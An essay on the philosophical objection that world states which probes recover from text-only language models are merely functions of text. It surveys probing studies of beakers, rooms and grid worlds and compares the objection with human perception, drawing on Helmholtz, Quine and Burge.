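# Language models, human perception and the objection that a world model is only a function of its input

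## World states found in language models, and the objection to them

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Since about 2021, researchers have reported that some language models trained only on text have internal states that track what a passage describes, such as who has the key or which beaker is empty. It is disputed whether these states have anything to do with meaning. One objection is that the model computes them entirely from the words it receives, so they don't represent anything beyond those words. The dispute leads to a comparison with human perception, which also starts from input.

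The computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), drew the distinction between form and meaning that most of the argument relies on. Form is the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or movements of the mouth or hands. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. They write it as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to evoke. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i. A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs each expression with its standing meaning, which stays constant across occasions. Standing meaning must also connect to something outside language, for instance through a way of testing whether a sentence is true. The intent behind "Open the window!" concerns a window, but an intent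 may also concern a bank account or a purely hypothetical world, so it can concern the imaginary beakers discussed below.

A text-only model is a neural network trained only on written text. It starts with random weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units affect one another. Training software cuts a passage into tokens (words or pieces of words), hides some of them, often just the next one, and has the network assign a probability to each candidate. The software then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right token more probable, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer updates that vector using the vectors of other tokens. No one adds labels for the situation the text describes, such as where a key is.

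Bender and Koller argue that "a system trained only on form has a priori no way to learn meaning." This claim covers both relations, M and C, and applies to any network design and any amount of text. They accept that such a system learns a useful reflection of meaning, and they exempt systems whose training data connect text to something else, such as photographs.

Bender and Koller illustrate the thesis with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat over an undersea telegraph cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus who can never see the islands, taps the cable and learns from statistical patterns to predict B's replies. Then O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult, O cannot tell what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but gets by with a compliment that B often used. When a bear attacks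 and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, O cannot help. Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2, a language model of the time, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Chatbots now handle such requests far better, which weakens the story as a prediction of behaviour. But better answers do not settle the thesis, which is about what the words are connected to.

### Beakers and rooms

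Researchers find out what a network's vectors contain by using probes, small classifiers that each read one chosen fact from the network's internal activity. They freeze the network, run many passages through it, and train the probe to predict a known fact from the vectors, such as whether the chest in a story is empty. Then they test the probe on new passages. They usually keep it linear, little more than a weighted sum, because a powerful probe might work out the answer itself, and its success would then not be evidence about the network.

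Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, used probes to look for world states, meaning the facts of the situation a text describes. They presented the result as an empirical response to Bender and Koller. They borrowed the information state from linguistics, where it means the set of all situations compatible with what a text has said so far. Relative to that set, a proposition such as "the chest contains the key" is true, false or unknown. If a story says that a chest contains only a key and continues "You pick up the key," the chest is now empty, although no sentence has said so.

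Li and colleagues worked with two sets of texts. The first, Alchemy, consists of human-written instructions for draining, pouring and mixing coloured liquids in seven beakers. They put a description of the starting contents before each sequence of instructions. Kim and Schuster (2023) give a small example of the task in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*. The first beaker has 1 unit of green, the second 2 of red and the third 3 of red, and the instructions are to pour the last red beaker into the first and mix. The first beaker ends up with 4 units of brown, the second still has 2 of red, and the third is empty. The second set, TextWorld, comes from a program that generates text adventure games. Its transcripts describe a room and then alternate between a player's actions and the game's responses. In these transcripts, some propositions stay unknown because the player has not looked everywhere.

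The networks were BART, with 139 million parameters (adjustable weights), and T5, with 220 million, both tiny by later standards. Both had already been trained on large collections of web pages, books or news. Li and colleagues trained them further (fine-tuned them) to continue Alchemy or TextWorld passages, then froze their parameters.

The probe has three parts. The first turns a candidate proposition, such as "the second beaker has 2 red", into a vector by running that sentence through the same network and averaging over its tokens. The second selects which vectors to use from the encoded passage. For Alchemy it averages the vectors of the words that gave the beaker's starting contents. These vectors can carry information about the final contents because the encoders in BART and T5 process the whole passage together, so later instructions can alter the vectors of earlier words. The third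 part, the only one that is trained, applies a linear transformation to the averaged passage vector and takes its dot product with each candidate's vector. The candidate with the largest product is the probe's answer. For TextWorld a similar classifier chooses between true, false and unknown.

Li and colleagues scored the probe's answers by the share of entities it got entirely right and by the share of states in which it got every entity right.

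| Source of the answers | Alchemy, per entity | Alchemy, whole state | TextWorld, per entity | TextWorld, whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Probe on BART | 75.0% | 7.6% | 95.2% | 48.7% |
| Probe on T5, no fine-tuning | 74.1% | 4.3% | 94.3% | 38.9% |
| Probe on a network with fine-tuning only | 62.8% | 1.5% | 81.2% | 14.4% |
| Probe on a network with random weights | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
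| Assume that nothing changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Guess the most frequent final state | 32.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

The 75% accuracy on Alchemy is much less impressive than it seems, because assuming that every beaker still holds what it started with already gives 62.7%, and a network with random weights gives slightly more. The whole-state figures are very low, but even if each of the seven beakers were right 75.5% of the time, with independent errors, all seven would be right together only about 14% of the time. The comparison supports the claim that most of the advantage over the no-change guess comes from general training on ordinary text. T5 loses little per-entity accuracy without fine-tuning, but it loses nearly all of that advantage without the general training.

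Information about a beaker's contents was also concentrated in the model's representations of the words describing that beaker. When Li and colleagues tried to recover the contents from the words describing a different beaker, accuracy was barely above the 32.4% achieved by guessing.

A fact may be recoverable from a network that doesn't use it, so Li and colleagues tested for use by editing the network's encodings. They took two Alchemy texts with the same starting description, one ending with an instruction to drain the first beaker completely and the other with an instruction to drain the second. In the encoding of the first text, they replaced the vectors for the second beaker's description with the corresponding vectors from the other text, creating a mixture that no real passage had produced. If the vectors represent the beakers' contents, the mixture should represent both beakers as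 empty, and the network should stop generating instructions to pour from either. With T5, 75.4% of the instructions generated from the mixture were consistent with both beakers being empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% from the two unedited encodings. With BART, the figures were 57.7%, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%.

### How the finding has held up

Kim and Schuster re-examined the Alchemy results and found that 87.6% of the test cases were trivial. In these cases, the beaker either had not changed or ended up empty, and an empty beaker can often be predicted from an instruction like "drain the fourth beaker" without tracking what came before. The probe was right on 86.8% of the trivial cases but only 3.1% of the rest. Li and colleagues' own error analysis of BART fits this closely, since every wrong answer was either the beaker's starting contents or "empty". However, they also report that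 a full decoder, much more powerful than a linear probe, recovered 53.5% of whole Alchemy states from BART's vectors and none from those of a random network, so the linear probe may have missed a good deal.

TextWorld has a milder version of the same problem, since always giving the most common answer from the training games scores 88.5%. Kim and Schuster point out that the vectors transplanted in the editing experiment always came from a text in which the beaker was drained. The vectors could therefore reflect the word "drain" even if the network doesn't encode contents in general. The survey *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls the experiment "tentative evidence", which seems about right.

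Better evidence came from testing what models write. Kim and Schuster built a cleaner task, in which objects move between seven boxes, and found that GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) mostly repeated the starting description. Only the GPT-3.5 models, whose training included a lot of code, tracked the moves to any degree. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, replaced the boxes with short, readable stories about someone tidying a room. Human participants named the right location 75.3% of the time, while two open models from 2024, each with about 70 billion parameters, made almost no mistakes. On a test that compares the probabilities of two continuations, a model with 410 million parameters reached human level. Replacing the objects' names with nonsense words changed accuracy by no more than three percentage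 points, so the models were not just relying on where particular objects are usually kept.

Language models rely less on a running picture of the scene than Li and colleagues supposed. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) probed CodeLlama-13B, a model trained heavily on code, at the point where a passage asks what is in a given box. Probes for the contents of that box were right nearly 90% of the time, while probes for where every mentioned object was stayed below 30%. The network seems to gather the relevant facts when it reaches the question, rather than updating a complete inventory along the way.

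### The input objection

These disputes concern how much of the world state the network contains, and in what form. The input objection applies even if the whole state is there. Its strongest support is a remark by Li and colleagues that the opening description and the instructions are enough, in principle, to compute what every beaker contains at every step. The experiment would hardly have been possible otherwise, since the probe needs correct answers to learn from. But a short program with a few rules for pouring and mixing could print the same answers, and few people would say it understands liquids.

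The argument below is a reconstruction. Similar arguments have been published, but apparently not this exact version. Bender and Koller are responsible only for their own thesis, which does not depend on this argument.

1. Every internal state of a text-only model is a function of its input history, and that history consists entirely of text.
2. A world state that a probe recovers from the model comes from such an internal state, so it is merely a function of text.
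3. If what a probe recovers from a system is merely a function of the system's input history, then recovering it shows no grasp of meaning.
4. Therefore a world state recovered from a text-only model shows no grasp of meaning.

The first premise needs a small qualification, because the network's design and random starting weights also affect its states, though neither adds information about the beakers. The objection depends almost entirely on the third premise, and within it on the word "merely", which can mean several different things. The premise is somewhat plausible. The number of letters in a passage is a function of the passage, and a network that keeps count of them has not thereby understood anything. Greater accuracy would not answer the objection, because a model that tracked every beaker without error would still be computing its answer from text.

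Bender and Koller come closest to the objection when they consider whether a network's internal representations might themselves be meanings. They answer that the representations are not standing meanings, because they lack interpretations, and are not communicative intents, because they don't help in building a coconut catapult. Their complaint is that the representations lack a link to the world, but a representation could have that link and still be a function of its input.

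Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, address a different suspicion, that the network only records the text and the probe supplies the semantics. They trained a network on small programs that steer a robot around a grid, showing it the grids before and after each program but never those in between. Probes recovered facts about the in-between steps, such as which way the robot was facing. Jin and Rinard then assigned the instructions different meanings and trained new probes to read the same vectors under those meanings. If the vectors only recorded the text, the new probes should have done about as well as the originals, but they did worse. This is decent evidence that the network had done some of the interpreting. It doesn't affect the third premise, because the network was still working only from text.

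*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025; a different Li) proposes the most similar condition. If the data already contain a model of the world, we learn nothing about what the network does by finding one inside it. Counts of which words occur near which others, for example, already hold a rough map of geography. The paper therefore calls a world model "learned" only if no comparably simple function could compute it directly from the input. Some networks will pass this test and others will fail, but no text-only model could ever pass the test set by the third premise, which raises the question of whether any other system could. The paper describes every system's input as the product of an observation function, the process that turns the state of the world into what the system receives. It applies the term both to a robot's camera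 and to people writing product reviews.

The parity reply extends this to perception, because human world models are also functions of the signals that the sense organs have delivered. The third premise would then rule out meaning in perception too, so the input objection overgeneralises.

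## Three things "merely a function of the input" can mean

"Merely" in the input objection could mean at least three things. The first, determination, is that the input alone is enough to compute the internal state. The second, triviality, is that the world state was already in the input, so neither the network nor the probe added anything of interest. The third, exhaustion, is that the internal state is about patterns in the input and nothing beyond them.

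A photocopy of a town map is a trivial function of the original, but it is still a map of the town. So neither determination nor triviality implies exhaustion. Exhaustion can also hold without triviality. Checking whether all the brackets match in a long computer program takes some work, yet a state that tracks this is only about the program's text.

If determination is true, we know where the network got its information. If triviality were true, the network would deserve no credit for the world state that a probe finds. Only exhaustion would directly undermine the claim that this state has meaning, because meaning in Bender and Koller's sense involves something outside language, and a state that is only about text would lack that.

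### Determination

Determination is true of text-only models, because the input text fixes the network's vectors, given the model's weights. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that language models built as transformers, the standard design, never give two different texts the same vectors. They ran billions of comparisons on six models without finding a collision, and wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact text from the vectors. The proof has conditions, but GPT-2 meets all of them, according to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026). So the text is also a function of the vectors, but nobody would conclude that it is about them, because being a function of something is different from being about it.

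The network's internal state depends only on the text and the weights. The text also determines the world state in Alchemy, but not always in TextWorld. A TextWorld player who starts in the bedroom can't strictly deduce that the kitchen has a refrigerator, although someone who has played many similar games might guess it. Li, Nye and Andreas had to train a separate network to identify which facts a transcript had made known.

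*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* examines whether a system could work out relations such as sameness of meaning from the indirect clues in text. It finds that a system could do so for languages that meet a strict condition called transparency. When the same expression can take different values in different contexts, the task can become uncomputable, meaning that no algorithm could do it. English has many such expressions, including "she" and "tomorrow", but a theorem about formal languages doesn't automatically apply to English.

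### Triviality

The best formal case for triviality comes from information theory. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat a probe as a way of estimating mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here T is a fact about the text, such as whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence, and R is the network's representation. H(T) is our uncertainty about T, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know R. Processing can lose information but can't create it, so the vectors that a network computes from a sentence S hold no more information about T than S does. If no two sentences share the same vectors, we can recover the sentence from its vectors, so the vectors hold exactly as much information about T as S does. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that, on this measure, looking for syntax in a network's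 vectors is "nonsensical", because we know the answer in advance. The same reasoning applies to looking for the contents of beakers in the vectors.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't explain what probes find. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that a transformer preserves its whole input even before training, when its weights are random. By the information measure, a random network therefore holds as much about the beakers as a trained one. Yet the linear probe did clearly better on the trained networks, so the difference must lie in how the information is arranged. Similarly, the number 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, but finding them still takes computation. *Conditional probing* (2021) makes the same point, that a representation can be more useful than the sentence because the network has done "work" on it. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021)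 replaces the measure with one under which processing can add information. Pimentel and colleagues themselves recommended studying how easy a fact is to extract, though they admitted that this is hard to define.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg build their definition of a world model around ease of extraction. They start with a world W and an observation function α from W to inputs X. A network computes outputs Y from those inputs. We can cut the network at some layer, so that a function f₁ leads from X to the internal activity Z, and a function f₂ leads from Z to Y. A world model is a simplified picture M of the world (nothing to do with Bender and Koller's relation M), and it comes with two maps. One, φ, leads to M from the world, and the other, g, leads to M from the internal activity. The network contains the world model if both routes from the world arrive at the same place:

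φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))) for every state w of the world

In practice a good approximation is enough. The table applies the scheme to their own example, a robot vacuum cleaner, and to Alchemy.

| Part | Robot vacuum cleaner | Beakers |
|---|---|---|
| World W | A living room | Seven imaginary beakers and what happens to them |
| Observation function α | A camera | Writing down the starting contents and the instructions |
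| Input X | Images | The passage |
| Internal activity Z | Activity at one layer | The encoder's vectors |
| Output Y | Commands to the motors | The next instruction |
| World model M | The robot's place on a floor plan | What each beaker holds now |
| Map g from Z to M | A simple readout | The linear probe |

Both maps into M must be simple. Simple usually means linear for g, but for φ it may only mean that a person could understand the map, because no one can write down a living room as a mathematical object. Without this restriction, any function of the internal activity would count as a world model. If g were very complex, its success would mostly show that the input held enough information to reconstruct M and that the network hadn't destroyed it.

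Simplicity alone doesn't rule out triviality, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add further conditions. A world model counts as "learned" only if no equally simple map leads straight from X to M, which is a stricter test than it sounds. Suppose the world is a system with three changing quantities, and the input is a series of readings of just one number. A network learns to predict the next reading, and its internal activity mirrors all three quantities. By a theorem of the mathematician Floris Takens, windows of seven successive readings (2n + 1 for n quantities) generally mirror them already, so the network may only have preserved what was in its input.

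Comparing simple maps from X with simple maps from Z can be unfair if one space is much larger than the other. In that case, they suggest replacing f₁ with a random function and checking whether an equally simple probe can still recover M.

The other conditions concern what happens after Z. A world model is "emergent" if no simple map leads to it from the output. In a network trained to rate how positive reviews are, a representation of positivity would not be emergent. A world model is "causal" if it affects what the network does. Their example is a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked the reviewer's sentiment. The network wrote negative reviews when researchers held that neuron at zero and positive ones when they held it at one. A world model may also be "local", which means it works only in some situations. They give the beaker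 study as an example, since nobody has shown that the beaker model matters when the text is about something else.

### The beakers under the test

The simplest way to predict the final contents from the passage is to copy the starting contents. Probes on the trained networks beat that rule by at least 12 percentage points and the random-network control by at least 10, so the beaker model passes the test for being learned.

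On BART, the probe's advantage over copying comes from the beakers that changed. Li, Nye and Andreas report that the probe misjudged 13.3% of the beakers that ended as they began and 44.6% of those that changed. Copying gets all the unchanged beakers right and all the changed ones wrong. Compared with copying, the probe loses about 8 points of overall accuracy on unchanged beakers and gains about 21 on changed ones, which gives the net improvement of 12.

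Those 21 points can't come from copying, but they could come from a slightly more complex rule that copies the starting contents and answers "empty" for any beaker that an instruction has emptied. Such a rule could get all of Kim and Schuster's trivial cases right, which would put its score well above the probe's. The rule isn't a linear map on the words, because it has to connect "drain" with the right beaker. The beaker model therefore still technically passes the test, even though a rule this simple isn't much of a world model.

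The evidence for emergence is stronger in the beaker model. An instruction to pour from the second beaker suggests that that beaker isn't empty but gives almost no information about the other six, so the contents can't simply be read directly from the output. The editing experiment provides evidence of causality, though every transplanted vector came from a text about draining.

Jin and Rinard (2024) give stronger evidence against triviality in *Latent Causal Probing*. They treated the training text as the effect of hidden variables, the in-between grids, and repeated their grid-world test with a stricter control. This time the scrambled rules made "turn right" turn the robot left, "turn left" move it forward and "move" turn it right. The form of the language does not favour the real rules over these.

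The probes did better with the real rules than with the control rules. For steps at which some training programs had ended, so that the network had seen finished grids of that kind, the margin was about 12 points with a small nonlinear probe and 15 with a larger one. For steps at which no training program had ended, it was about 4 and 7. Raw accuracy was higher for the second group (52% and 58%, against 48% and 51%), so accuracy without a control can be misleading. Jin and Rinard also proved that, under their conditions, a positive margin means that some of the probe's success comes from what the network learned. The scrambled rules in their earlier experiment did not meet those conditions.

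A network that learns to predict its data well does not automatically acquire a world model. Drożdż and Heilbron point to a network trained on routes through a city, which made nearly perfect predictions with an incoherent internal map, and to networks trained on the paths of planets, which did not recover Newtonian mechanics.

So triviality is an empirical charge, and it is false of some text-only models. But passing these tests does not answer exhaustion. The definition requires M to come out the same whether it is reached directly from the world or through the text. M is then a function of both, and the definition does not establish that M is about the world rather than the text. For example, if the world is a set of computer programs, the observation function is copying, and M is the matching of brackets, a network could meet every condition with a model that is only about text. Li, Viégas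 and Wattenberg don't claim otherwise. They think asking whether a network "understands" invites confusion, and they offer their question as a replacement.

### The argument from explanation

The best argument for exhaustion is that the text explains everything the state does. If a network writes "drain the third beaker", the passage and the weights fully explain why. Adding that the third beaker contains something doesn't improve the explanation, because that fact affects the network only through the words. In the notation above, I(W; Z | X) = 0, which means that for a given network, once we know the text, we learn nothing more about the internal activity from knowing the world. The weights add no other link to the world, since they came from random numbers and more text. If we can explain what a state does without mentioning beakers, it seems unnecessary to say that the state is about beakers.

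The objector still has to explain why probes find a match with the world. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes how this could happen. Some language models compute vectors for colour words that are arranged a little like the colours themselves, with similar colours close together. But the ways people use "turquoise" and "navy" may have a similar arrangement. The network might rely only on the match with word use, which would make the match with colour a side effect. Likewise, people seldom write "pour out the second beaker" just after "drain the second beaker", and a state in the network could track that habit without being about whether the beaker is empty.

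However, the text itself has causes. Because people know that an emptied beaker is empty, they don't write about pouring from it. In Jin and Rinard's grid world, if the robot is one space short of its destination, the last command is probably "move", so a network that tracks the hidden grid can predict that command better. The text explains why the network produces a certain word after a certain passage, but we need the process that produced the text to explain why a state that matches the hidden grids is so useful for prediction. An objector could instead cite the entire body of training text, which would account for the weights, but the match between the network's states and the grids would then look like a coincidence.

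A more basic problem with the argument is its assumption that if one cause is enough to explain a state's behaviour, the state can't be about anything earlier in the causal chain. In a counterexample adapted from Jin and Rinard, an office worker decides whether to take an umbrella purely from the weather forecast. Once we know the forecast, the weather itself doesn't help explain the worker's decision, yet the worker is surely thinking about rain.

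The assumption also undermines the objector's own conclusion. Once we know all the activity at one layer of a network, the text adds nothing to our explanation of the output (I(Y; X | Z) = 0). By the same reasoning, each later layer would be about only the activity in the layer before it, not the text, and a state of the visual system would be about the retina. The objector needs another reason to stop at the text rather than one step further in or out. The obvious candidate is that the network's contact with the outside ends at the text, but that is a claim about causal contact and needs its own defence.

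### What would count as a pattern in the text?

Exhaustion also depends on what counts as a pattern in the input. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), a study of a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, describes the sceptical view as the claim that the network relies on "surface statistics", a long list of correlations that don't reflect the process behind the sequence. This version can be tested. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) recounts that researchers changed the network's internal representation of the board without changing the transcript of moves, and the predicted moves shifted to fit the changed board. Some of these boards could not arise from any legal series of moves. The unchanged transcript can't explain the shift, and it is hard to see which correlation among legal games would correspond to an impossible board.

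The objector could fall back on a broader claim that anything computable from the text is a pattern in the text. No experiment could refute that, but it only repeats the point that the input determines the model's state. The fact that the second beaker is empty would then count as a pattern in the text, and we would still need an argument that the state isn't also about the beaker.

None of this proves that the state is about the beaker. A text has many causes, including the writer's mood, spelling habits and keyboard, and a state isn't about all of them. The same text may also fit several histories. Jin and Rinard note that a single training example could equally come from a world where "put marker" moves the robot to a random square, and "turn right" brings it back, puts down a marker and then turns it. More examples rule out most of these alternatives, but only where the text bears on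 them. In Alchemy, the text also traces back to people thinking about imaginary beakers, so no real beaker or liquid is among its causes.

Williams suggests that what a state is about depends on which match the network's success relies on, and he takes the standard of success from training. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone wrote about it. "Warsaw" would now be the wrong answer to a question about Poland's capital, but it would still be the best prediction of the next word, so it would count as a success for a network trained only to predict text. Further training on human ratings of honesty and helpfulness changes the standard, because the raters penalise answers for being false.

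This doesn't establish exhaustion for purely predictive networks. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues, a network could represent the world as a means of predicting the next word. Williams gives the example of a network imitating someone who is bad at geography. It might start from the real capitals and then distort them, or it might go straight from one set of word patterns to another without using the real capitals.

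To tell these apart, Williams proposes using cases where the facts and the word patterns diverge. "Australia" probably appears more often with "Sydney" than with its capital, Canberra, and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with Abuja. Researchers could shift a network's vectors towards the real relation between countries and capitals, or towards the pattern of word use, and see which shift improves its predictions more. In the nearest existing experiment, which Williams attributes to Chen and colleagues in 2023, researchers moved the vectors for cities away from their true coordinates, and the two models tested became much worse at naming the country each city is in. But the researchers didn't compare this with word patterns, and they scored the answers by whether they were true, although both models had been trained only on prediction. So exhaustion remains a reasonable hypothesis about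 particular networks. For the input objection to succeed, exhaustion would have to follow from the mere fact that a network's states are functions of text, which is a much stronger claim.

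## The empiricist reply: perception is also computed from its input

The parity reply applies the objection's inference to vision. The eyes receive patterns of light, and the brain works out from them where things are. If a state that is a function of text is only about text, then a visual state, which is a function of light, should be only about light. Hardly anyone accepts that conclusion. Someone who sees a chair across the room has learned something about the chair.

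The reply can be set out in three lines.

1. Given the state of the perceiver's nervous system, a perceptual state is a function of the signals from the sense organs.
2. Perceptual states are about things in the world, such as how far away a chair is.
3. Therefore a state can be a function of a system's input and still be about something beyond that input.

The empiricist reply removes one reason to deny that a text-only model's states have meaning, but it gives no reason to think they do.

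### Distance from two images

Suppose a person's eyes are 65 mm apart and both point straight ahead, and a small lamp sits in front of the point midway between them. The lamp is a little to the right of where the left eye points and a little to the left of where the right eye points. Its image therefore lands off-centre on each retina, in opposite directions. By similar triangles, each image is off-centre by f × (B/2) / Z, where f is the distance from the eye's optical centre to the retina (about 17 mm), B is the distance between the eyes, and Z is the distance to the lamp. The two shifts together make up the disparity, d = f × B / Z, which we can rearrange to get the distance:

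Z = f × B / d

If the disparity is 0.55 mm, the distance is 17 × 65 / 0.55, or about 2,000 mm, so the lamp is about 2 m away. Real eyes turn inwards towards what they look at, and the brain uses many other cues, but the simple version is enough for the argument. The calculation uses two images and two measurements of the person's head. The lamp affects the result only through the images, yet the result is a distance in metres, and it is correct only if the lamp is that far away.

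A stereogram is a pair of flat pictures, one for each eye, that gives an impression of depth. If a screen 1 m away shows the left eye a dot 16.25 mm left of centre and the right eye a dot 16.25 mm right of centre, the lines from the eyes through the dots meet 2 m away. The disparity is again 0.55 mm, and the formula again gives 2 m, but there is no dot at that depth. The estimate is wrong even though the disparity and the calculation are correct, which would be impossible if the estimate were only about the two images.

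### Helmholtz and Quine

The idea that perception works from signs is much older than language models. In his 1878 Berlin address *The Facts in Perception*, the German physicist and physiologist Helmholtz began with the finding that the kind of sensation depends on which nerve is excited, whatever excites it. Pressing on the eyeball or passing an electric current through the eye makes a person see light. The same radiation looks like light to the eye and feels like heat to the skin. Different causes can also have the same effect within one sense. Red mixed with greenish blue looks white, and so does yellow mixed with ultramarine.

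Helmholtz concluded that sensations are signs of things, not images of them. An image has to resemble its object in some way, as a statue resembles a body in shape, but a sign only has to be consistent, so that similar objects in similar circumstances produce similar signs. He thought this was enough to learn how the world behaves, because regularities among things produce regularities among their signs. If a kind of berry develops red pigment and sugar together as it ripens, our sensations of redness and sweetness will also go together, even though the sensation of red doesn't resemble the pigment.

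This answers one version of the worry about text, that the word "beaker" is nothing like a beaker. On Helmholtz's account, the sensation of white is nothing like its causes either. He thought people learn to see in much the way a child learns a first language. Words are arbitrary signs, and the child learns them only from examples of their use, since no one can explain to a child without language that these sounds are supposed to mean something. The child later understands them without effort and can't remember the examples. But the child in his comparison hears words while surrounded by the things they describe, and Helmholtz gave bodily movement a large part in learning to see. His account therefore supports the claim that signs needn't resemble what they are signs of, but not the claim that written signs alone are enough.

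The philosopher Quine (1969) wrote in *Epistemology Naturalized* that the stimulation of the sensory receptors is "all the evidence anybody has had to go on, ultimately" in forming a picture of the world. He described a person as a physical system that receives a "meager" input, patterns of radiation at various frequencies, and eventually produces a "torrential" output, a description of a three-dimensional world and its history. Light falls on the retina in two dimensions, but people see in three without conscious inference.

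Quine's lecture also helps answer exhaustion, the claim that a state is about nothing beyond patterns in the input. This is an old philosophical theory when applied to human beings. David Hume identified physical objects with sense impressions, so that talk about an apple was talk about sights and tastes. In 1928 Rudolf Carnap proposed a more careful scheme for translating whole sentences about the world into sentences about experience, using logic and set theory. By 1936 he had given up on a full translation. Quine's explanation was that a single sentence about an object usually predicts no experiences by itself. "There is a chair in the next room" leads us to expect the sight of a chair only if the lights are on, the door opens and our eyes are working. When the prediction fails, any of these assumptions could be the false one.

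So a person's picture of the world can be a function of stimulation even if it can't be restated, sentence by sentence, as claims about stimulation.

However, Quine's views only partly support a defense of text-only models. He held that human beings work from input, but also that learning what words mean must rest ultimately on sensory evidence. He pointed out that children learn their first words in the presence of things that affect both them and the speaker. He would probably have rejected the suggestion that text is as good an input as light.

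### Recent versions of the reply

Scott Alexander's short story *Meaningful* makes the comparison through a series of overheard arguments. Two children read an AI's sentence about boys splashing each other with water, and they disagree about whether the AI understands water or knows only relations between words. One of two chemists listening says that the children themselves know only relations between sense-data, because they connect a clear, shiny look with a cold, wet feel but know nothing of hydrogen and oxygen. Two angels then say much the same about the chemists.

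In a comment under the story, Alexander says that people can relate one system of knowledge to another, but that there is no such thing as grounding a purely formal system in "the Real Thing". This is a much stronger claim than the parity reply, which is compatible with grounding being possible. His sceptical chemist also shows that someone could accept that text-only models and human perceivers are alike, and conclude that neither knows anything about water. That would be consistent, but it would turn the input objection into a general scepticism about knowledge. Most people who raise the objection want to say that language models lack something that people have.

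In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and B. A. Levinstein accuse a different argument, the "stochastic parrots" view, of overgeneralising. They describe this view as the claim that language models only reproduce statistical patterns, because they were trained only to predict the next word. They answer that human cognition also involves a lot of pattern recognition and statistical learning, and that people often accept that vision networks trained on patterns represent features of the world.

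That answer is about training, while the input objection is about what a state is computed from. A network that learns to trade shares from news reports takes only text as input, even though it was not trained to predict words. Training only on prediction doesn't require text either, since a network can be trained to predict the next frame of a video from a camera. So Goldstein and Levinstein's point is different from the parity reply, though it has the same form.

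They treat the lack of senses as a separate challenge. One of their answers is that a sufficiently capable system could form hypotheses about whatever produced the text it reads, as scientists do about things too small to observe. They admit there is little direct evidence that language models form explicit hypotheses of this kind. Still, the suggestion fits vision quite well, because the depth formula relies on the assumption that a single object produced both images, which is false in the stereogram.

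Perceptual processing begins when an organism responds to a source of signals, such as light waves, pressure waves or chemicals in the air. Yetman (2025), in *Text as a source of perceptual signal*, argues that human-written text carries enough information about the world to be another such source, and that recent language models are receptive to it in the right way. He concludes that symbols can be grounded in a system that takes in only text, though he doesn't conclude that language models perceive anything. By contrast, Harnad (2025), in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, holds that grounding requires a robot's ability to sense and act on the things that words are about.

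Yetman's conclusion is stronger than the parity reply needs, and harder to defend. People take in text too, and reading that a bridge has collapsed is not seeing the collapsed bridge, however detailed the report. Perception must therefore involve more than carrying enough information. Yetman can agree, since he doesn't go as far as calling language models perceivers, but the step to grounding then depends on something that reading and perceiving share. A defender of the parity reply doesn't have to identify what they share, only to show that being computed from input disqualifies neither.

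### Which readings overgeneralise?

How much of the input objection the parity reply defeats depends on what "merely a function of the input" means.

If the objection means only that the input determines the state, it rules out all of perception. The philosopher Tyler Burge calls the equivalent fact about perceivers the proximality principle. According to this principle, if a perceiver's psychological make-up is held constant, the same stimulation of the sense organs will produce the same type of perceptual state, unless something malfunctions or interferes. In much the same way, a text determines a network's vectors, given the network's weights. Burge considers the principle basic to nearly all scientific study of perception. Goldhaber (2019) examines it in detail in *Does perceptual psychology rule out disjunctivism in the theory of perception?*, and doubts Burge's reasoning for that claim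 but grants the principle for the sake of argument.

Triviality is different, because most of perception isn't trivial. Before the brain can use a disparity, it has to match each spot in one eye's image to a spot in the other's. Judging the lightness of a surface is also harder than it seems. Goldhaber notes that the black print on a page outdoors may reflect ten times as much light as the white paper did indoors, but the print still looks black, so the visual system can't judge lightness only from the amount of light a surface reflects. An objection that ruled out only trivial states would therefore exclude very little of perception.

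The triviality reading might rule out a few very simple responses, such as a cell that fires faster in brighter light. Burge wouldn't object to that. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' account of his book on perception, *Origins of Objectivity*, he applies the term "representation" only to states that surface stimulation can't largely explain. For him, representation begins with perceptual constancies, which are capacities to represent something as the same despite large changes in stimulation. The triviality reading therefore doesn't clearly rule out too much. But it also can't rule out every text-only model, because some of them pass the tests for nontrivial processing of their input. The objector could switch to the information measure that Pimentel and colleagues used, by which processing never adds information. But by that measure, the two retinal images already contain all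 the depth information that the brain could extract from them, so the objection rules out perception again.

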